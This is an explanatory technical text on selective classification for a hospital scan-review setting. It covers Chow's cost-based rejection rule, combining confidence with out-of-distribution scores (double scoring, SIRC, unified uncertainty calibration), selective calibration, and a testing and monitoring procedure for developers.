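A hospital that uses a neural network to read scans has to decide whether to act on each prediction or send the scan to a doctor. How it makes that decision determines how much it needs calibrated probabilities and how much it needs a good ranking of predictions by reliability.

### When errors and reviews have known costs

Suppose an error that nobody notices costs 10 and a review costs 1. If a prediction has probability p of being right, accepting it costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, while reviewing it costs 1 whatever p is. Accepting is cheaper when 10 × (1 − p) is below 1, which means when p is above 0.9. In general:

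accept if the probability of being right > 1 − cost of a review / cost of an error

This is Chow's rule. Chow (1957) took this approach to character recognition, assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. Later papers often give an error a weight of 1 and a rejection a weight of c. The rule then rejects a prediction when its top probability is at most 1 − c, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so c = 0.1 again gives a threshold of 0.9.

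The calculation assumes that a review always finds the right answer. If doctors get 2% of the reviewed scans wrong, the expected cost of a review is 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2, and the threshold falls to 0.88.

Some errors are more harmful than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows that, for any set of losses, a classifier should choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, and decline to answer if even that exceeds the loss from a review. Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 50, a false alarm 5 and a review 1, and the network gives a tumour a probability of 0.05. The expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for answering "no tumour" and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 for answering "tumour". Both exceed 1, so the hospital should review the case even though the network gives "no tumour" a probability of 0.95. This calculation needs calibrated probabilities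 for every class, not just the predicted one.

Calibration errors matter only if they move a prediction across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability is on. With a threshold of 0.9, estimating a probability of 0.99 as 0.96 changes nothing, but estimating 0.85 as 0.92 means accepting a prediction that should go to a doctor. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

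### When the number of reviews is fixed

If the hospital's doctors can review 200 of every 1,000 scans, the hospital can send them the 200 whose predictions the score ranks as least reliable. This doesn't require probabilities, because the result depends only on how well the score ranks predictions. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that this is true of any score used with a threshold.

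Franc and colleagues prove more generally that the best rule has the same form whether a user wants the lowest total penalty, the highest coverage at a given error rate, or the lowest error rate at a given coverage. The rule accepts a prediction if its expected loss is below a cutoff and, if necessary, chooses at random among predictions exactly at the cutoff. Any score that ranks predictions in the same order as their expected loss can therefore be used for all three goals by changing only the cutoff.

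However, the hospital cannot tell from a ranking alone whether the reviews are worth their cost. If the 200 lowest-ranked predictions were right 95% of the time, each review would cost 1 and save only 0.5 on average. The hospital would need labelled examples or a calibrated probability to discover this.

### What a second score can save

Suppose the network makes 1,000 predictions with a calibrated probability of 0.9, so 100 of them are wrong. Chow's rule gives no reason to accept these predictions rather than review them. Now suppose a reliability indicator is high for 800 of them, which are right 96% of the time, and low for the other 200, which are right 66% of the time.

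| Policy | Errors accepted | Reviews | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Review all | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Review 200 at random | 80 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Review the 200 with a low indicator | 32 | 200 | 0.52 |

The indicator nearly halves the cost, even though the probability of 0.9 was perfectly calibrated, because it adds information that the probability left out. Grouping loss, discussed in an earlier section, measures this missing information.

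The saving depends on how much the two groups differ in accuracy. If the same groups were right 91% and 86% of the time, reviewing only the second would cost 0.92 per case instead of 0.52. The two accuracies must also fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Splitting predictions with 0.97 confidence into groups that are right 98% and 93% of the time would save nothing, because accepting both groups would still be the lowest-cost choice.

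### Fitting several scores together

Instead of converting the network's confidence and the indicator into probabilities separately, developers can fit a single curve to both scores, which extends Platt scaling:

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × first score + b × second score + c)))

The values of a, b and c are chosen using held-out predictions with known outcomes. Let the first score be the log-odds of the confidence, log(p/(1 − p)), and the second be 1 for a high indicator and 0 for a low one. With a = 1, b = 2.51 and c = −1.53, the curve reproduces the example, changing a confidence of 0.9 to 0.96 if the indicator is high and 0.66 if it is low.

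The same curve gives 0.91 to a prediction with a confidence of 0.8 and a high indicator, so the hospital should accept it. A prediction with a confidence of 0.95 and a low indicator gets 0.80 and should go to a doctor. Using confidence alone, the hospital would have made the opposite decision in both cases. But both values depend on the assumption that the indicator shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every confidence level, which developers should check on held-out data.

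They also need enough examples with a low indicator. With only 20, the standard error of that group's estimated accuracy would be about 0.11, and the estimate could fall close to the threshold.

A joint fit captures only the kinds of error in its data, so a consistency score, for example, is most useful against corruptions that developers expect and have labelled. When only the order of the predictions matters, developers can average ranks, as Detavernier and De Bock do, or train a score for ranking. Franc and colleagues propose a training loss that closely approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and works with any classifier.

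### Two gates

Ordinary held-out data contain no inputs from unknown classes, so a joint fit on them cannot learn how to treat such inputs. Many systems therefore use two separate tests, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the prediction is likely to be right:

accept if familiarity score ≥ first threshold and correctness score ≥ second threshold

With two gates, the doctor can also see why a scan needs review. A scan that fails the familiarity gate may show a disease that was not in the network's training data, while one that fails the correctness gate may show an ambiguous case of a known disease.

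Each gate also rejects some correct predictions. If each accepts 95% of the correct predictions, the two together accept between 90% and 95% of them, depending on how much their rejections overlap. In the example, suppose the hospital already reviews the 200 predictions with a low indicator and adds a familiarity gate that rejects 5% of the other 800 at random. The 40 extra reviews cost 40 and catch 1.6 errors on average, which saves 16, so the gate adds 24 to the total cost. Each input from an unknown class that the gate stops saves 9, the cost of an error minus the cost of a review. The gate lowers the total cost if, for every 1,000 familiar inputs, it stops at least three from unknown classes that would otherwise have been accepted. A hospital that doesn't know how common unfamiliar scans are can still judge whether they are likely to be more common than that.

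### How much double scoring helps

Li and colleagues, in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested two gates of this kind, which they call double scoring. They used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the correctness score and tried many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors as the familiarity score. The table gives the AURC (lower is better) for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, counting accepted OOD inputs as errors.

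| Score | CIFAR-100, near OOD | CIFAR-100, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Mahalanobis score alone | 0.340 | 0.465 | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis score | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance alone | 0.221 | 0.347 | 0.261 | 0.103 |
| MSP and nearest-neighbour distance | 0.197 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.079 |

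On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis score reduced the AURC by 21% with far OOD inputs and by 6% with near ones. The best second score also raised F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. With near OOD inputs, F1 rose from 67.4 to 67.7 on CIFAR-100 and from 70.6 to 70.7 on ImageNet. With far OOD inputs, it rose more, from 57.0 to 59.2 on CIFAR-100 and from 79.1 to 79.6 on ImageNet.

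These comparisons favour double scoring by design. The F1 measure uses whichever pair of thresholds works best on the evaluation data, including pairs whose second threshold is so low that everything passes, so two scores cannot do worse than one. The double-scoring version of AURC has the same advantage because it takes the lowest error rate at each level of coverage. Only the size of a gain is informative, and even a useless second score could produce a small gain by chance.

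One set of results in the paper contradicts this guarantee. F1 was 67.5 with near OOD inputs when ViM, a detector that combines logits with internal features, was the familiarity score and the MSP was the correctness score. It was 47.3 when the two scores swapped roles. Because the rule for accepting an input is the same either way, the difference must come from how the researchers did the calculation, so it is not evidence about which score suits which gate.

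In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance. They chose them using CIFAR-100 images as familiar inputs and CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, then tested them with handwritten digits as OOD inputs. They used ReAct as the familiarity score, which limits unusually large activations before computing an OOD score.

| Scores used | F1, thresholds fixed in advance | F1, best thresholds for the test data |
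|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Double scoring still beat the better single score, but by only 1.1 points. Using thresholds chosen for a different kind of OOD input lowered its performance by 5.9 points. The best MSP threshold was 0.93 on the first set of images and 0.37 on the second, so finding suitable thresholds was a bigger problem than choosing between one score and two. The researchers say threshold selection remains underexplored and suggest using generated images to represent possible shifts.

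The threshold with the best F1 may also be the wrong one for a user with known costs. In the hospital example, accepting all 1,000 predictions gives an F1 of 0.90 and accepting only those with a high indicator gives 0.85, but the second policy costs about half as much.

Better training helped more than a second score in some of these tests. Li and colleagues developed a training method that uses blended and altered images, searches for flat minima and averages the network's parameters. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. When the MSP was the only score, the method also lowered the AURC with near-OOD inputs from 0.202 to 0.173, a larger reduction than any second score achieved with ordinary training.

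### Adding a second score to the softmax

If the hospital would send both likely errors and unfamiliar scans to the same doctor, it does not need to tell them apart. Xia and Bouganis (2022) build a single score on this idea in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They observe that many OOD detectors improve on the MSP partly by giving higher scores to familiar inputs that the network misclassifies. This helps to identify familiar inputs but not to avoid errors.

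Their method is called Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It keeps the MSP as the main score and lowers it when a second score, s, is unusually low:

SIRC score = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b × (s − a)))

Developers calculate the mean and standard deviation of s on familiar data, then set a to three standard deviations below the mean and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average s, the exponential term is only 0.05, so the MSP determines the ranking almost alone. When s is three standard deviations below the mean, the term is 1, and an image with an MSP of 0.9 ranks like an image with an average s and an MSP of 0.81. At five standard deviations below, the term is 7.4, and an image with an MSP of 0.9 ranks like one with an average s and an MSP of 0.20.

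The correction has less effect on very confident predictions because it multiplies 1 − MSP. For example, an image with an MSP of 0.999 and an s five standard deviations below the mean only drops to the rank of an image with an MSP of 0.992 and a typical s. SIRC can therefore still miss a confident error on an unknown class unless s is extremely low.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Their second score was the size of the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions of variation, with the sign reversed so that unusual images score low. The table shows the share of each kind of bad input that passes when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions.

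| Score | Errors on familiar images | Near OOD objects | Wildlife photographs | Random noise | Average over nine OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52% | 60% | 33% | 57% | 43% |
| ViM | 78% | 80% | 57% | 0.3% | 38% |
| SIRC | 52% | 60% | 34% | 11% | 35% |

ViM had a better OOD average than the MSP but accepted far more ordinary errors and near OOD objects. SIRC improved the average while losing almost nothing elsewhere, because it relies on the MSP when the second score is uninformative. Setting its threshold requires only labelled familiar data.

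Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, analyse the same joint problem and argue that reusing existing scores for errors and OOD inputs may be inadequate. They derive estimators for combining such scores. In Li and colleagues' tests, one of these estimators performed almost identically to SIRC. With far OOD inputs, both lowered the AURC on CIFAR-100 from 0.368 to about 0.356, but with the ImageNet transformer they were slightly worse than the MSP (about 0.103 against 0.098). Xia and Bouganis designed and tested SIRC on convolutional networks, so users of transformers should check whether it helps.

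### Unified uncertainty calibration

A familiarity gate either accepts or rejects an input, even when the input is just above or below the threshold. It also ignores the classifier's confidence, so it may reject an unusual cat photograph that the network would classify easily. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) replaces the gate with a probability that the input belongs to none of the known classes.

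Developers start with labelled held-out images of known classes and a score for how unfamiliar each image is. They relabel the most unfamiliar 5% as "unknown". They then fit a curve that converts the score into an extra logit for "unknown", minimizing the negative log-likelihood on these labels. For a new image, they apply softmax to the ordinary logits and the extra one together.

The cat photograph from the first section has logits of 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0. If its logit for "unknown" is 3.0, the probability of cat falls from 0.77 to 0.60 and "unknown" gets 0.22. With an "unknown" logit of 5.0, the two probabilities become 0.25 and 0.68, and the system declines to answer. A higher cat logit could outweigh the same unfamiliarity, which is impossible with a fixed gate.

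Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared the method with a gate on ImageNet. The table gives error rates for two unfamiliarity scores. Errors include declining to answer for a known class and giving any answer for an unknown one.

| Test images | Largest logit, gate | Largest logit, unified | Mahalanobis, gate | Mahalanobis, unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images of known classes | 25.2% | 25.4% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
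| Corrupted images of known classes | 67.7% | 68.2% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| Near OOD (NINCO) | 77.2% | 75.0% | 30.8% | 30.4% |
| Far OOD (wildlife photographs) | 51.8% | 48.3% | 16.5% | 14.3% |

The unified method usually did slightly better on unknown classes and slightly worse on corrupted images. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in most tests, but with a nearest-neighbour score it raised the ECE on artistic renditions of known classes from 54.5% to 57.4%. The choice of score mattered much more than how it was combined with the logits. The Mahalanobis score rejected many more unknown objects but also many more known ones.

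The gate's results with the Mahalanobis score also show why developers need separate data for the final test. The gate's error rate was 24.9% on the held-out images used to set the threshold and 34.1% on new images from the same collection. The threshold was set to reject 5% of the held-out images, but it probably rejected a much larger share of the new images.

The probability of "unknown" should not be taken literally either. The examples it is based on are unusual images of known classes, and the developers chose their 5% share. Real unknown objects may look different and be much rarer or more common, so the method cannot calibrate this probability for them in advance.

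### Deciding when a probability can be believed

Sometimes the user needs the probability itself. If a patient has a 30% risk of developing lung cancer, a prediction of "no cancer" will probably be right, but knowing the risk could change the patient's care. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, therefore propose withholding a probability when it is likely to be inaccurate, rather than when the prediction is likely to be wrong. They call a system selectively calibrated if, for any probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of the accepted cases that were given that probability.

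Suppose a network's risk estimates are accurate for scans from one machine but 0.3 too low for scans from another. If 80% of the patients with a stated risk of 0.2 were scanned on the first machine and 20% on the second, the event happens in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 26% of them. Rejecting scans from the second machine leaves only accurate estimates, without changing any of them.

Fisch and colleagues train a small network to make this selection. Its inputs are the classifier's probabilities and several measures of how unusual the example is, such as its distance from the nearest training examples. They train the network on altered versions of the training set to prepare it for unfamiliar data, and can concentrate on the versions where calibration is worst. They tested it on corrupted photographs and on 1,337 lung scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Calibration error,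 averaged over levels of coverage, was typically 18% to 25% lower than when they selected cases by confidence.

On the lung scans, selecting by confidence also kept mainly patients with a very low predicted risk and rejected a disproportionate number of those who later developed cancer. Selecting by unfamiliarity alone sometimes made calibration worse than accepting every case. The trained selector largely avoided both problems, but its success depends on altered training data that resemble the real shifts. Training networks to be unsure about OOD inputs can worsen their calibration on familiar ones, and Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, uses selective calibration to offset this effect.

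The predictions a system should accept for selective calibration can differ from those it should accept to avoid errors. In the hospital example, all 1,000 predictions at 0.9 are calibrated as a group, so a system designed only for selective calibration could accept them all without reducing the cost. Accepting only the 800 with a high indicator halves the cost, but these are right 96% of the time, so the stated 0.9 is too low. Developers who filter predictions should therefore recalibrate on the accepted cases before showing the probabilities to users.

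### A procedure for developers

Developers should split the held-out labelled data into three parts. They use one to fit temperatures and joint curves, another to set thresholds, and the last only for the final test. All scans from one patient belong in the same part, because near-duplicates in different parts make results look better than they are. Each part needs enough wrong predictions as well as enough examples.

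The next step is to measure the baselines, which are the MSP, with and without temperature scaling, and the logit margin. An ensemble is also worth including if the system has enough compute to run one. A new indicator should reduce the expected loss or the error rate at the threshold the system will use, not just raise the AUROC. Developers should also compare the gain from a second score with the gain from putting the same effort into a more accurate classifier.

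When the threshold is based on costs, Chow's rule determines it. Choosing a threshold to meet a target error rate requires labelled examples, but unlabelled examples are enough when the number of reviews is fixed. Fisch and colleagues give a bound which implies that, with 1,000 unlabelled inputs from the same source as future ones, the true coverage has a less than 1% chance of falling more than 5 percentage points below the target.

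No threshold can be optimal for every share of OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis note that users can decide how heavily to penalize accepting such an input, but they can't control how many arrive and probably know little about that number. Developers can calculate the share at which their decision would change. The 800 predictions with a high indicator include 32 errors, and accepting these predictions is better than reviewing them as long as no more than 53 inputs from unknown classes also receive a high indicator. If 40% of unknown-class inputs did so, the limit would be reached when about 133 of them arrived with every 1,000 familiar inputs, or 12% of the total.

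Each kind of input needs its own test, because an average over all of them depends on an arbitrary mixture.

| Inputs | Desired result | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Accept right predictions, refer wrong ones | Cost, error rate and calibration among accepted predictions |
| Known classes that look different | Accept those that the network still gets right | The same, for each kind and strength of change, and the share of right predictions referred |
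| Unknown classes, near and far | Refer all | Share accepted, separately for near and far |
| Attacked | Refer, or classify correctly | Share of attacked inputs accepted with a wrong prediction |

Testing should include at least one kind of shift that was not used to design or tune the system, because a detector tuned on one kind can fail on another, as the Mahalanobis detector did. The attacks should be designed both to fool the classifier and to pass every gate.

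After deployment, review provides labels only for predictions that the system rejected. In the hospital example, an estimate from these cases alone would put the network's accuracy at 66% instead of 90%, so someone also has to check a random sample of accepted predictions. If the true error rate among accepted predictions is 4%, a sample of 400 should contain about 16 errors, give or take 4, so finding 32 would be strong evidence that the rate has changed.

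A change in the inputs can give an earlier warning, because even before labels arrive, developers can track the share of cases each gate rejects. But Fisch and colleagues point out that a shift in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. A sudden rise in rejections is therefore a reason to label more accepted cases before changing the system.

If the new labels show that the probabilities are wrong but the ranking still works, developers can refit the temperature or the joint curve. They should weight the rejected and accepted cases to match their shares of all inputs, because doctors label nearly all the rejected cases but only a few of the accepted ones. The cost threshold stays at 0.9 unless the costs have changed, but developers need to reset a cutoff on an uncalibrated indicator. If the indicator no longer separates right predictions from wrong ones, the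 hospital should review more cases until developers retrain the network or find a better indicator.
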